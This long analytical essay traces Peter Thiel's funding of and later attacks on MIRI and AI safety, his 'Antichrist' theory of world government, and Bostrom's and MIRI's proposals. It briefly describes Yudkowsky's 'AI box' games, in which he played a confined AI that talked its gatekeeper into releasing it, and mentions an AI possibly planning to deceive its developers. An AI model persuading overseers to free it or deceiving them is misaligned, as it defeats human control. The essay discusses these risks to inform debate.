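Yudkowsky also tried to show that people couldn't rely on confining such a machine. In his "AI box" experiments, he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. He won in March and July 2002 and again on 21 August 2005. Three games against acquaintances prove little about real AI, but they show that he was concerned about whether it could be contained. In 2005 the institute was also giving talks on AI and existential risk, and Yudkowsky was writing chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. When Thiel began funding the institute that December with his first matching gift, it was already worried that AI might kill everyone.

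The best evidence for Thiel's version is that the early institute also tried to build AI, so a donor in 2008 could truthfully have said he was paying people to make AI arrive sooner. In 2007 Ben Goertzel, who wanted to create general AI and was running his own company, became the institute's director of research. The next year a grant from the institute helped start OpenCog, Goertzel's open project for building such a system, and eleven interns worked on it that summer with money from Google.

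The institute then lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. That year the institute told the tax authorities that its new purpose included improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". Thiel went on giving for about five more years, so he did not treat this change as the moment when transhumanists became Luddites.

In April 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, the director of the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, announced that the institute would spend less effort on public outreach and more on the mathematics of friendly AI. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion that October between MIRI's leaders and Holden Karnofsky, the charity evaluator who had questioned the staff in 2011. Muehlhauser described a project in "probabilistic metamathematics" that had come out of a workshop. Karnofsky asked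 whether such work would directly improve the outcome from AI and whether it would reach the right people. He suggested that MIRI was trying both to do something useful and to attract a suitable community, and Yudkowsky replied, "I guess so."

Nobody in that exchange sounds like a Luddite, but nobody sounds in much of a hurry either. In 2015, the year Thiel formed his bad impression, MIRI held six introductory workshops between May and August on subjects such as logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Someone who wanted AI soon could fairly have found this disappointing. Thiel's word "escapist" is harder to judge, because he may have meant the wider social scene around the institute more than its research.

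MIRI's formal purpose from 2013 to 2015 was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". Its list of ways to do this ended with building such an intelligence itself, "as necessary", with "humane, stable goals". MIRI was still reporting this to the tax authorities in the year Thiel stopped giving.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published the post, titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", on his website LessWrong on 1 April 2022. Thiel told his audience the month but not the day. At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!", then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title and that answer were jokes but the gloom was sincere. So Thiel was right to take the gloom seriously, but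 MIRI had not adopted a new strategy. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook. In a survey the previous year, the five MIRI researchers who replied put the chance of AI going badly wrong at between 66 and 98 per cent.

The post's argument is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved it and that he did not expect anyone else to solve it in time. He thought the work of Chris Olah, a researcher who tries to work out what is going on inside AI systems, would at best let someone at DeepMind warn the managers that a system might be planning to deceive them. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know. They would carry on because they would not be certain the warning was right and their competitors would be close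 behind.

For people who accept this, "trying to save the world" is a discouraging goal, because even excellent work leaves the chance of success near zero. Yudkowsky proposed that they aim instead for "dignity", which he defined as humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising the chance of survival from 50 to 67 per cent doubles the odds and earns one point. So does raising it from one in 10,000 to about two in 10,000. Work that makes survival more likely can therefore earn as much dignity when the chance is near zero as when it is even.

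This is almost the opposite of lying down to die. When an imaginary reader asks whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, Yudkowsky answers, "Don't be ridiculous." Much of the rest is advice on how to keep working without hope. He warns against pretending that a doomed scheme will succeed, and against lying or breaking other moral rules out of desperation, since doing so would almost certainly not save anyone.

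Thiel read out the opening summary, in which Yudkowsky writes that humanity isn't going to solve the problem "or even try very hard". He told his audience that people who won't try very hard don't deserve to die with much dignity. But Yudkowsky was complaining about humanity. He thought his own institute had tried, and he regretted that the rest of the world had not sent thousands of brilliant students to help.

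Thiel was not alone in disliking the post's tone. In one of the first replies, a LessWrong reader rejected the whole framing as "tantamount to giving up". Yudkowsky admitted in the post that he had burned himself out to some degree when survival had looked more like an even chance, and that he was now taking some time off and "trying a little less hard". The blogger who transcribed Thiel's talk wondered whether the institute had suffered "a failure of nerve", which is a plausible guess for the spring of 2022.

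But the post does not support the word "Luddite", because Yudkowsky never asks anyone in it to halt AI. He considers what would happen if DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both became frightened and stopped, and concludes that Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later. When he wrote the post, he had lost hope in restraint as well as in mathematics. Thiel presented good evidence of despair as evidence of a wish to slow things down.

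### From despair to a demand

The despair had been growing for a long time, including while Thiel was still a donor. According to the *Financial Times*'s paraphrase, Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, thought in 2014 that there was only a 5 per cent chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where leading AI researchers took the danger more seriously than he had expected, but he later lost that hope. One LessWrong reader's summary of a podcast interview says Yudkowsky concluded in 2015 that he had no workable plan. If that is right, Thiel may have noticed a real change of mood. But the summary is second-hand, and Soares was more hopeful for at least part of that year.

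In December 2020, Soares acknowledged on MIRI's behalf that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI repeated this in its 2024 strategy update, where it also advised staff to "just ditch" any old and typical MIRI belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong.

Yudkowsky publicly demanded a halt in March 2023, two months after Thiel spoke at Oxford. An open letter had just proposed a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems, and he argued in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduces his reasoning. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Scientists usually get to learn from failed attempts, but he expected a failed first attempt at superhuman AI to kill everyone.

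The next day, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky for The Lunar Society and asked what the point was, since governments would probably not agree. Yudkowsky said he had thought so too, and had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry rather liked it. He said that not even trying seemed "to lack dignity". He was no more afraid of AI than he had been a year earlier, but he had changed his mind about public support.

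MIRI as a whole followed. It suspended its newsletter in July 2022 while it rethought its strategy, and in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) announced that "our new top priority is broad public communication and policy change". Its leaders had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments. In 2025 they put most of their effort into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an *Atlantic* article quoted by Gizmodo, Yudkowsky also called for "a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty".

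The institute did change, and by 2024 Thiel's complaint that it wanted to slow AI down was true. It was much less true when he made it. In January 2023 MIRI had not yet begun to campaign for a halt, and in 2015 it was teaching people about logical uncertainty. Thiel correctly anticipated where the institute was heading, but he described the change as if it had already happened.

Others have also made this history sound more consistent than it was. Gizmodo's reporter wrote that Yudkowsky has "basically been saying the same thing for decades", which overlooks his early wish to rush and how late he began asking for a stop. MIRI (2025) told prospective donors that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI "without catastrophic outcomes". That is a fair summary of most of those years, but it omits that the founders started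 out wanting AI as soon as possible.

### When Thiel stopped giving

The end of Thiel's gifts is harder to date than the beginning, because MIRI publishes each donor's total without saying when they gave. It counts donors as recent if they gave at least $500 within the past five years. In April 2026 it listed the Thiel Foundation among past contributors, which means the foundation had given MIRI less than $500 since the spring of 2021. Timelines, which volunteers compile, puts the end of his funding in 2015. That fits what Thiel said at Oxford and the recollection of a LessWrong writer who followed him and believed in 2024 that he had been inactive in the circle for about a decade.

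If Thiel did leave in 2015, it was just before the institute became well funded. Other donors paid for the campaign he objects to. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research, and in October 2017 it promised $3.75 million more over three years. A fundraiser that winter brought in $2.5 million from more than 300 people, with the largest gift coming from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million. When MIRI held another fundraiser at the end of 2025, its first for six years, a single fund offered to match the first $1.6 million, about as much as Thiel's foundation ever gave the institute.

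Thiel has been fairly consistent about the speed of progress since his 2007 interview with *Reason*, but his account of what he was funding has shifted more. In 2011 he praised the institute for wanting AI to be friendly. Later, at Oxford, he recalled a group that wanted faster progress with some care added. He may have seen it that way all along, because the institute in its early years appealed both to people who wanted AI soon and to people who feared it. It could no longer appeal to both once its leaders decided that careful developers would not be the first to build AI. Anyone who believed them had a reason to want everyone else to slow down, but Thiel did not believe them.

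### How Yudkowsky's circle has answered

Yudkowsky does not seem to have replied to Thiel's account point by point. Gizmodo reported Thiel's remark about "Greta or Eliezer" without any response from Yudkowsky. The nearest thing to an answer is his description of his own career in a 2023 TED talk, which a reader transcribed as *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He said that he had more or less founded the field two decades earlier, when nobody else thought it worth working on. He had wanted to start early "so we'd be in less of a drastic rush later", but said, "I consider myself to have failed."

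By this account, Thiel's money was meant to fund twenty years of safety work while AI was still weak, so that the answers would be ready when they were needed. Yudkowsky's account fits the institute's work from about 2003 onwards better than Thiel's description of it as "accelerationist utopian" does, but it leaves out the first years, when Yudkowsky wanted to rush AI development.

Readers of LessWrong have discussed Thiel more freely. The person who shared the Oxford video, in *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, objected that Thiel gave no direct argument against AI risk and did not mention anyone else's. One reader agreed with Thiel that the alarm had gone too far, and wanted engineers to keep building and deal with the bad effects along the way. Another pointed out that people could use the same speech to defend riskier work on nuclear weapons or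 viruses.

Perhaps the best case for Thiel came from a reader in a separate discussion, who suggested that he was criticising a culture more than a theory. On this reading, the people worried about AI might have most of their technical facts right but still have absorbed a general habit of stifling new technology, which would affect their conclusions. It is reasonable to suspect this of any group, but nobody can settle the question without examining the technical arguments, which Thiel did not address.

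Some donors have had a different complaint. If Yudkowsky lost faith in his plans in 2015 and said so plainly only in 2022, people gave money for seven years to an effort whose leader privately expected it to fail. LessWrong readers have argued about whether this was wrong of him. One thought that donors might feel angry but that nobody has a moral duty to publish their estimate of the chance of extinction. MIRI also made its progress hard to follow by keeping most of its research secret by default from 2018. Its staff later listed this among the possible reasons donations had fallen. Thiel has never accused the institute of hiding its pessimism from him, and if he left in 2015, he missed most of those years.

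Yudkowsky, at least, has kept much of the old transhumanism. In the "Death with Dignity" post he describes himself as close to "a typical liberaltarian science-fiction fan", which is how he grew up, and distances himself from the subcultures that came later. The *Time* essay discusses how long it might take to make superhuman intelligence safe, which suggests that he has wanted it built. He has also said that humanity should "back off and augment", meaning stop racing to build smarter machines and make humans more intelligent first. He thinks such people might be able to solve the safety problem, which he could not.

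Max More's extropians would have recognised that plan at once. One LessWrong reader raised an objection to it that Yudkowsky has spent most of his life making about machines, asking him why people with greatly enhanced minds would pay any attention to what the rest of humanity had wanted.

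## What has Thiel said against AI safety and effective altruism since 2023?

At Oxford in January 2023, Thiel complained about one institute and one gloomy blog post. He has since expanded the complaint into a theory of how a world tyranny could arise, and has applied it to effective altruists, regulators, the pope and a former American president. He has done this mostly in talks and interviews. Some have published transcripts, but many of the talks were private, and the public knows about their contents only from leaked recordings and attendees' written accounts.

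| Date | Occasion | How his words got out |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | Interview with Tyler Cowen, Miami | Published transcript |
| 2024 | Joe Rogan's podcast | Published recording |
| 8 October 2024 | Interview at the Hoover Institution | Published transcript |
| June 2025 | Interview with Ross Douthat, *New York Times* | Published interview |
| September and October 2025 | Four lectures, San Francisco | Leaked recordings |
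| 2025 and July 2026 | Two essays with Sam Wolfe, *First Things* | Print |
| January 2026 | Talk in Paris | Press reports |
| March 2026 | Lectures in Rome | Press reports |
| 30 June 2026 | Panel at the Aspen Ideas Festival | Reporters' accounts |
| 24 September 2026 | Podcast with Mathias Döpfner | Published recording |
| 28 September to 19 October 2026 | Four lectures, Nashville | Leaked recordings, attendees' accounts |

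### The 2024 interviews

Most of Thiel's theory already appears in *Political Theology*, the transcript of his interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler. Thiel began by saying that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously", and that there was a lot of truth in the fears about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too. But he added another existential risk to the usual list, "a one-world totalitarian government", which he found at least as scary as the others. He often calls this the one-world state.

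He then made the same point in biblical terms, saying that people who worry about Armageddon, the final catastrophe, should also worry about the Antichrist, perhaps even more, because he comes first. Thiel admires two novels about the Antichrist from before the First World War, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and one by the English Catholic writer Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a dictator takes over the world, and Thiel thinks they share a plot hole, because the dictator gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember and people sell him their souls for no apparent reason.

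Thiel thinks that after 1945 a novelist could easily have explained how an Antichrist comes to power. He mentioned "One World or None", a short film by nuclear scientists, and summed up its message as a warning that the world would blow up unless a world government got the bombs. In Thiel's view, an Antichrist could take power "by constantly talking about Armageddon", because people frightened of a real danger would hand him control.

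Thiel brought AI safety into the theory by describing a 2019 essay by Bostrom on how to stop the risks from AI. By Thiel's account, Bostrom first considers changing the culture so that nobody has heterodox ideas, and then says the world really needs effective global government, effective policing and control over the computing power used for AI. "That sounds to me at least as scary as the AI," Thiel said. He probably meant "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which is about dangerous inventions of every kind.

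Cowen thought the world was much more likely to fall into disorder than to come under a single ruler. Thiel answered that he would have agreed just after the attacks of September 2001, when he would have expected terrorism everywhere. But the attacks led to the Patriot Act and close monitoring of people and their money, he said, and it had become hard even to keep an illegal Swiss bank account. He took the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

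Thiel also criticized effective altruists and the Bay Area rationalists around LessWrong. He said they advertise reason but privately think the mind is "spaghetti code", a tangled program that can never get anything right and can at best become "a little bit less wrong". He compared this view to Calvinism, the branch of Protestantism that teaches that sin has corrupted every human faculty. He objects to both because he thinks they distrust people's ability to reason and make choices.

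Thiel brought up China only near the end, when he wondered aloud whether AI would help America or China more. He mentioned an "intuition" that effective altruists are doing "what the CCP wants". On this view, the Chinese Communist Party wants language models stopped because they are disruptive. He gave no evidence and did not quite say that the intuition was his own. Still, he linked AI safety with Beijing two years before he said anything similar about the pope.

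In October of that year, Peter Robinson interviewed Thiel at Stanford. According to the Hoover Institution transcript, Thiel said he was "not on the Luddite side" of Silicon Valley's debate about AI, but he also said, "I do believe the effective altruists are winning the argument." He fairly summarised their case as the view that AI could go wrong in many unusual situations and that nobody quite knows how it will work. He gave the example of military drones. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its human operator, so armies have a reason to build drones that need no operator.

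He also criticized people who worry about existential risk for "not being apocalyptic enough". Each of them seemed to care about a single danger. The nuclear people talked only about bombs and Thunberg only about the climate. Thiel wanted to put them all in a room, make them argue about which dangers mattered most, and then add the one-world state to their list. He thought it belonged there partly because nobody could reverse it, and he thought it was the solution they all had in mind, whether or not they admitted it.

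Thiel also saw a possible benefit in the stagnation he has deplored since 2009. He said that science had perhaps been a trap that humanity was building for itself, and that "maybe going very slow was better than racing towards Armageddon". He thought humanity might have destroyed itself by now if technology had advanced as the optimists of the 1960s expected. President Kennedy's confrontation with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended safely in 1962, but Thiel doubted that it would end safely every time if it were repeated. He said he wanted "some narrow path" between Antichrist and Armageddon, much like the "straight and narrow path" of his 2008 essay.

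### San Francisco, 2025

In June 2025, Thiel told Douthat that he feared someone who would try to take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and offering regulation as the cure. He thought that in this century, such a person was much more likely to resemble Thunberg than a mad scientist. When Douthat suggested that the Antichrist might find the surveillance technology of Thiel's company Palantir useful, Thiel replied that he obviously did not think he was building it for that.

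Thiel gave the San Francisco lectures that autumn for the ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian non-profit. The wording is fairly reliable, because more than one outlet obtained recordings and the main quotations match. In the Cowen interview, Thiel had described Bostrom as the writer of an alarming essay. Eighteen months later, he called the Antichrist "a Luddite" and counted Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

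According to Reason's report on the second lecture, Thiel expects frightened people to build something like the "Leviathan" of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who used the name for a state strong enough to frighten everyone into keeping the peace. Thiel expects the Antichrist to use it "to take over the world".

In the third lecture, Thiel listed "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as parts of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". He connected this with the passage in Revelation in which nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast. So AI oversight is only one of the things that alarm him. By his reasoning, an official who negotiates tax treaties and has no interest in AI could be helping to build the same system.

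Thiel called the United States "the natural candidate for Katechon" and for the Antichrist as well. The katechon is the unnamed force in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians that holds back the Antichrist. Thiel had told Cowen that the same power could play both parts because opponents tend to grow alike, and he pointed out that the Roman emperor Claudius, who in his reading held back Nero, was as much an emperor as Nero was. He believes that anti-communism was the katechon from 1949 to 1989, but that after it won, the people running it stayed on and it became a project to govern the world. In San Francisco he therefore called America "ground zero" of both the one-world state and the resistance to it.

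Thiel also raised a possibility that has little to do with Luddites. He feared a Catholic "caesaropapist" state, in which the same authority controls both government and church. He worried that Vance, who is Catholic, was "too close to the Pope", and hoped that the reports of conflict between them were true and that there would be more. He declined to give the audience a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told them to think for themselves.

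### In print, in Paris and in Rome

Thiel's two essays with Sam Wolfe in *First Things* deserve extra weight because he had time to choose his words and meant them for the public. In the first essay, published in 2025, Thiel and Wolfe looked for the Antichrist in literature, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* and *Gulliver's Travels* to the comic *Watchmen*. *Watchmen* fits their theory especially well because one of its characters fakes an alien attack to frighten the superpowers into peace.

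The second essay came out in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it portrays the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who talks about "safety, ethics, and global coordination", aligns different countries' regulations, and uses existential risk to justify his authority. The argument draws on Solovyov and Pope Benedict XVI. Fortune credited it with "genuine theological seriousness" but remarked that the description fits everyone who wants to regulate Thiel.

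This administrator is milder than the Luddite of San Francisco. Many people want governments to agree on common rules for AI, though very few want to stop all science. Thiel has also said that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even an effective altruist.

Much less is public about his talks in Europe. He spoke behind closed doors in Paris in January, and Fortune (2026) reconstructed the main points from *Le Monde* and Politico. Thiel had begun to connect the Antichrist with what he called the "end of modernity", and Thunberg was still his central example. He treated environmentalism, technology regulation and global governance as signs of a spiritual struggle over the future of the West.

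The reaction to Thiel's lectures in Rome was better documented than the lectures themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes a writer in *Avvenire*, a newspaper owned by Italy's bishops, who said that Thiel "does not believe humanity can be redeemed". The writer accused him of wanting a rich elite to replace democracy and guard humanity against the Antichrist, and thought Thiel's definition of the Antichrist covered "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". *Avvenire* published the article in the week before Fortune's report, when the lectures had hardly begun, so the writer was probably responding mostly to what Thiel had said elsewhere.

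### The pope and China

Thiel's dislike of recent popes did not begin with AI. When Cowen asked Thiel in 2024 why he had not become a Catholic, Thiel said his two-word rebuttal to Catholicism was "Pope Francis". The Advocate reports that Thiel called Francis's successor, Leo XIV, "a woke American pope" before the Rome lectures.

Pope Leo gave Thiel a stronger reason in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. In this book-length letter on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI, Leo called on world leaders to regulate the technology.

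Thiel attacked the encyclical on 30 June at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, on a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The discussion was not recorded, according to The News International's *Tech billionaire accuses Pope Leo XIV of aiding China on AI* (2026), so his quotes come from reporters. *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, a CNN report (Walters, 2026), says he accused the pope of "inadvertently" serving as a "Chinese communist agent". According to the fuller Spanish version, CNN Chile's *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV*, he argued, to laughter from the audience, that people in the West might heed Leo's call for AI to be "disarmed" but China would not, which would slow only one side in the race.

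In Aspen, Thiel also accused Anthropic, a leading AI company, of planning to rig the 2028 election for the Democrats. CNN Chile notes that he offered no evidence, and Anthropic referred reporters to a blog post about election integrity and political bias. Thiel also called the European Union a bad AI, meaning a bureaucratic system that turns its citizens into background characters in a computer game.

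Thiel stated the China argument more carefully in a podcast with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. Constantin (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*, quotes him: "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope." Thiel added that Americans might, so the encyclical was in effect working for the party. He now said explicitly that he was not calling Leo an agent, only a "useful idiot for the CCP". Because the podcast is public, his argument should be judged by this version.

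Thiel made this argument against Bill Joy in 2007 and now makes it against the pope. An atheist could accept every step of it. It is also somewhat at odds with his religious argument, because if China ignores the rules, the West is at a disadvantage but the world has no single government.

### Nashville

Thiel gave the Nashville lectures at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee, a Masonic hall, and the organisers tried hard to keep them private. Smiley's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (2026) describes guards collecting notebooks, pens, Bibles and make-up on the first night. Smiley says her own notebook disappeared. But Motycka's *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* reports that the local paper, the *Nashville Scene*, had several full transcripts and recordings less than an hour after the lecture ended.

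Politico also obtained recordings of the first two evenings, which Tuddenham quotes. Thiel asked why so many public figures had suddenly started talking about AI, and concluded that they wanted popularity. "Obama knows the Democrats have no ideas, but they can at least oppose AI," he said. He said Pope Leo needed something popular to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals, "and he found it in AI".

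In San Francisco, Thiel had portrayed the Antichrist's helpers as wrong but apparently sincere. In Nashville he accused Obama and the pope of opportunism, a charge that does not require him to show that their worries about AI are mistaken. He also exaggerated what Obama had proposed. In September, Obama had urged Democrats to prepare a clear plan for AI and a framework for public discussion if they won back the House of Representatives, which does not amount to opposing the technology.

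Thiel's remark that effective altruism "has brainwashed" many of the people working on AI comes from the same recordings. In 2023 he had criticised a small charity for losing its nerve, but now he was saying that its way of thinking had spread through AI companies. He had some recent evidence for that. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had publicly backed him. This does not show that effective altruism had brainwashed any of them, since people who build a technology may have their own reasons to fear it.

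*Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) is a hostile attendee's account of the third lecture, on 12 October. By this account, Thiel said that people supported science enthusiastically until the atom bomb made them afraid of it, and that the managers governments appointed to deal with this fear then halted progress. He named Yudkowsky as one of the people who had "crippled progress" in AI and in new financial instruments, though the phrase may be the attendee's. He also held out a handful of cash, asked whether anybody wanted it, and gave it to someone who did, to argue that people need the freedom to pay whom they like and that the Antichrist would take that freedom away.

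The attendee clearly thought Thiel was a crank, but the part about money matches the San Francisco recordings closely enough to be believable. The Nashville account also repeats the history Thiel had told at the Hoover Institution two years earlier, except that it presents the fear as only harmful, while at Hoover he had wondered whether it had kept everyone alive.

Thiel had also become readier to tell people what to do than he was in San Francisco, where he left the choice to his audience. *The Global Capital of Protestantism* (Hale, 2026) quotes the end of the last lecture from a tape made secretly in the hall. Hale's newsletter campaigns for Pope Leo, but the words are Thiel's own. Thiel called Nashville "arguably the global capital of Protestantism", warned the audience that they would lose if they gave up on "the battle of ideas", and told them to "get over your inferiority complex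 and fight".

Motycka complained that after about six hours of lectures, Thiel had still not identified the Antichrist. Thiel has described several types who might fill the role, including the Luddite, the kindly administrator and the ruler who is both emperor and pope, and he has named a number of people as helpers. But he has never said that any one living person is the Antichrist, and the closest he has come is "someone like Greta or Eliezer." The VisuNews attendee thought he was hedging his bets like an investor. Smiley thought that Thiel had, perhaps by accident, made a good case that he himself fits the role, since he has enormous wealth, political influence and a company that helps governments watch their citizens.

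## Does his argument that AI safety leads to world tyranny hold?

Thiel's argument does not need the Bible. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, thinks his willingness to raise the subject deserves attention "whether you are secular or religious". Joe Lonsdale co-founded Palantir with Thiel and is hardly neutral, but he is right that the political part can stand alone. He builds on something Thiel told Douthat in June 2025, that the "default political solution" people have for existential risks is "one-world governance". Without the theology, the argument runs roughly like this:

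1. Technology creates existential risks, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and perhaps AI.
2. When people take these risks seriously, the answer they reach for by default is a single authority over the whole world.
3. An authority strong enough to control a dangerous technology everywhere would be totalitarian, and with no rivals left it would be very hard to remove.
4. A lasting world tyranny would be about as bad as the catastrophes it was supposed to prevent.
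5. Therefore, people who spread fear of these risks help to bring about something just as bad, whatever they intend.

Thiel and the people he attacks agree on more than the lectures suggest. Thiel accepts that the dangers exist, and Bostrom accepts that a world tyranny could be as bad as Thiel says. Thiel wants the one-world state on the list of existential risks, but Bostrom's 2002 list already included a misguided world government that stops technological progress and a repressive totalitarian regime that covers the globe.

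Thiel's argument that AI safety leads to world tyranny depends on two disputed steps. He has to show that people who fear AI want a world authority, and that the authority they want would be totalitarian.

### Bostrom's two remedies

Bostrom comes closer to saying this than anyone else Thiel has named. His 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be un-invented.

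Bostrom's main example is an altered history of the atom bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, but he imagines that anyone could have built one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government might try to ban nuclear physics or confiscate all the glass, but curious students would work out the secret and pieces of glass would lie around for years. A few people in every country would want to destroy a city, and some of them would do it.

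Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. This means that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is the way the world is now. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group that plans something terrible. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

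Bostrom rejects giving up technology altogether and changing people's motives as general solutions. He considers the first unrealistic and thinks the second does little good if a single destructive person is enough to cause a catastrophe. That leaves preventive policing, meaning surveillance good enough to catch nearly everyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

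Bostrom describes what the policing might look like in a passage called "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send sound and pictures to a computer. If the software flagged something suspicious, an officer would watch the feed and could send police or a drone. Bostrom says he chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose. He calculates that the system would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

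Bostrom says other things that will alarm people who share Thiel's fears. He considers a biological weapon that would let one person kill billions, and says that a state that refused to monitor its citizens in that situation, perhaps because it valued personal freedom "too highly", would be a delinquent member of the international community. He also says that, for his hypothesis, it would suffice for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

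But Bostrom does not want to stop science. He writes that halting all technological development would be so harmful that it would be an existential catastrophe "in its own right". He offers the two remedies to make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development" even if there is a black ball in the urn. In the meantime, he would slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect people, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

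Bostrom says that the world would need a world government, along with the policing, to be safe from every kind of black ball. That is not quite a recommendation, though Thiel told Cowen that Bostrom thinks the world really needs one. Bostrom leaves open whether a black ball exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. He warns that a surveillance system, even one that nobody switches on, risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology captured it, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress". He doesn't say which of these arguments outweigh the others, and suggests that people might begin with smaller measures such as background checks in certain biology laboratories.

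These caveats are sincere, but they take up a small part of the essay. Bostrom says he will spend almost no time on the downsides because people already know them. He ends by telling anyone with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental change in those areas may be the only general protection. So Thiel has some reason to find the essay frightening, although he presented its conditional argument as a demand.

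The essay is also a poor guide to what anyone wants to do about AI. Bostrom's neck cameras are meant to guard against weapons that any individual could build at home. He puts the race to build superintelligence in a different category, in which a few powerful organisations each have a reason to take risks because another might get there first. He thinks an agreement that the organisations cannot break would help with that problem, but doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help much.

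### From airstrikes to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky called for that sort of agreement in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for a training run, and lower the cap as programmers learned to do more with less. There would be no exceptions for armies. Countries would track every advanced chip sold, and if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the halt.

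Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how extreme Yudkowsky's proposal was. One called it a good policy and described it as international treaties "with teeth". Another replied that it went considerably further, because he was proposing to attack countries that had never signed such a treaty.

The second commenter was right about that, but Yudkowsky was not asking for a world state. His plan depends on separate governments with their own air forces, and some of those governments would threaten others. Its most obvious danger is a war between nuclear powers, which in Thiel's terms is closer to Armageddon than to the Antichrist.

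Two and a half years later, MIRI's staff wrote out a full agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of its executive council. The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about four times the permitted number of operations. People could keep using existing models.

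To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway would first face sanctions, then any other measures the members chose to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting it once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and the world had set up a jointly monitored project to build the technology carefully.

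### Is a treaty a world state?

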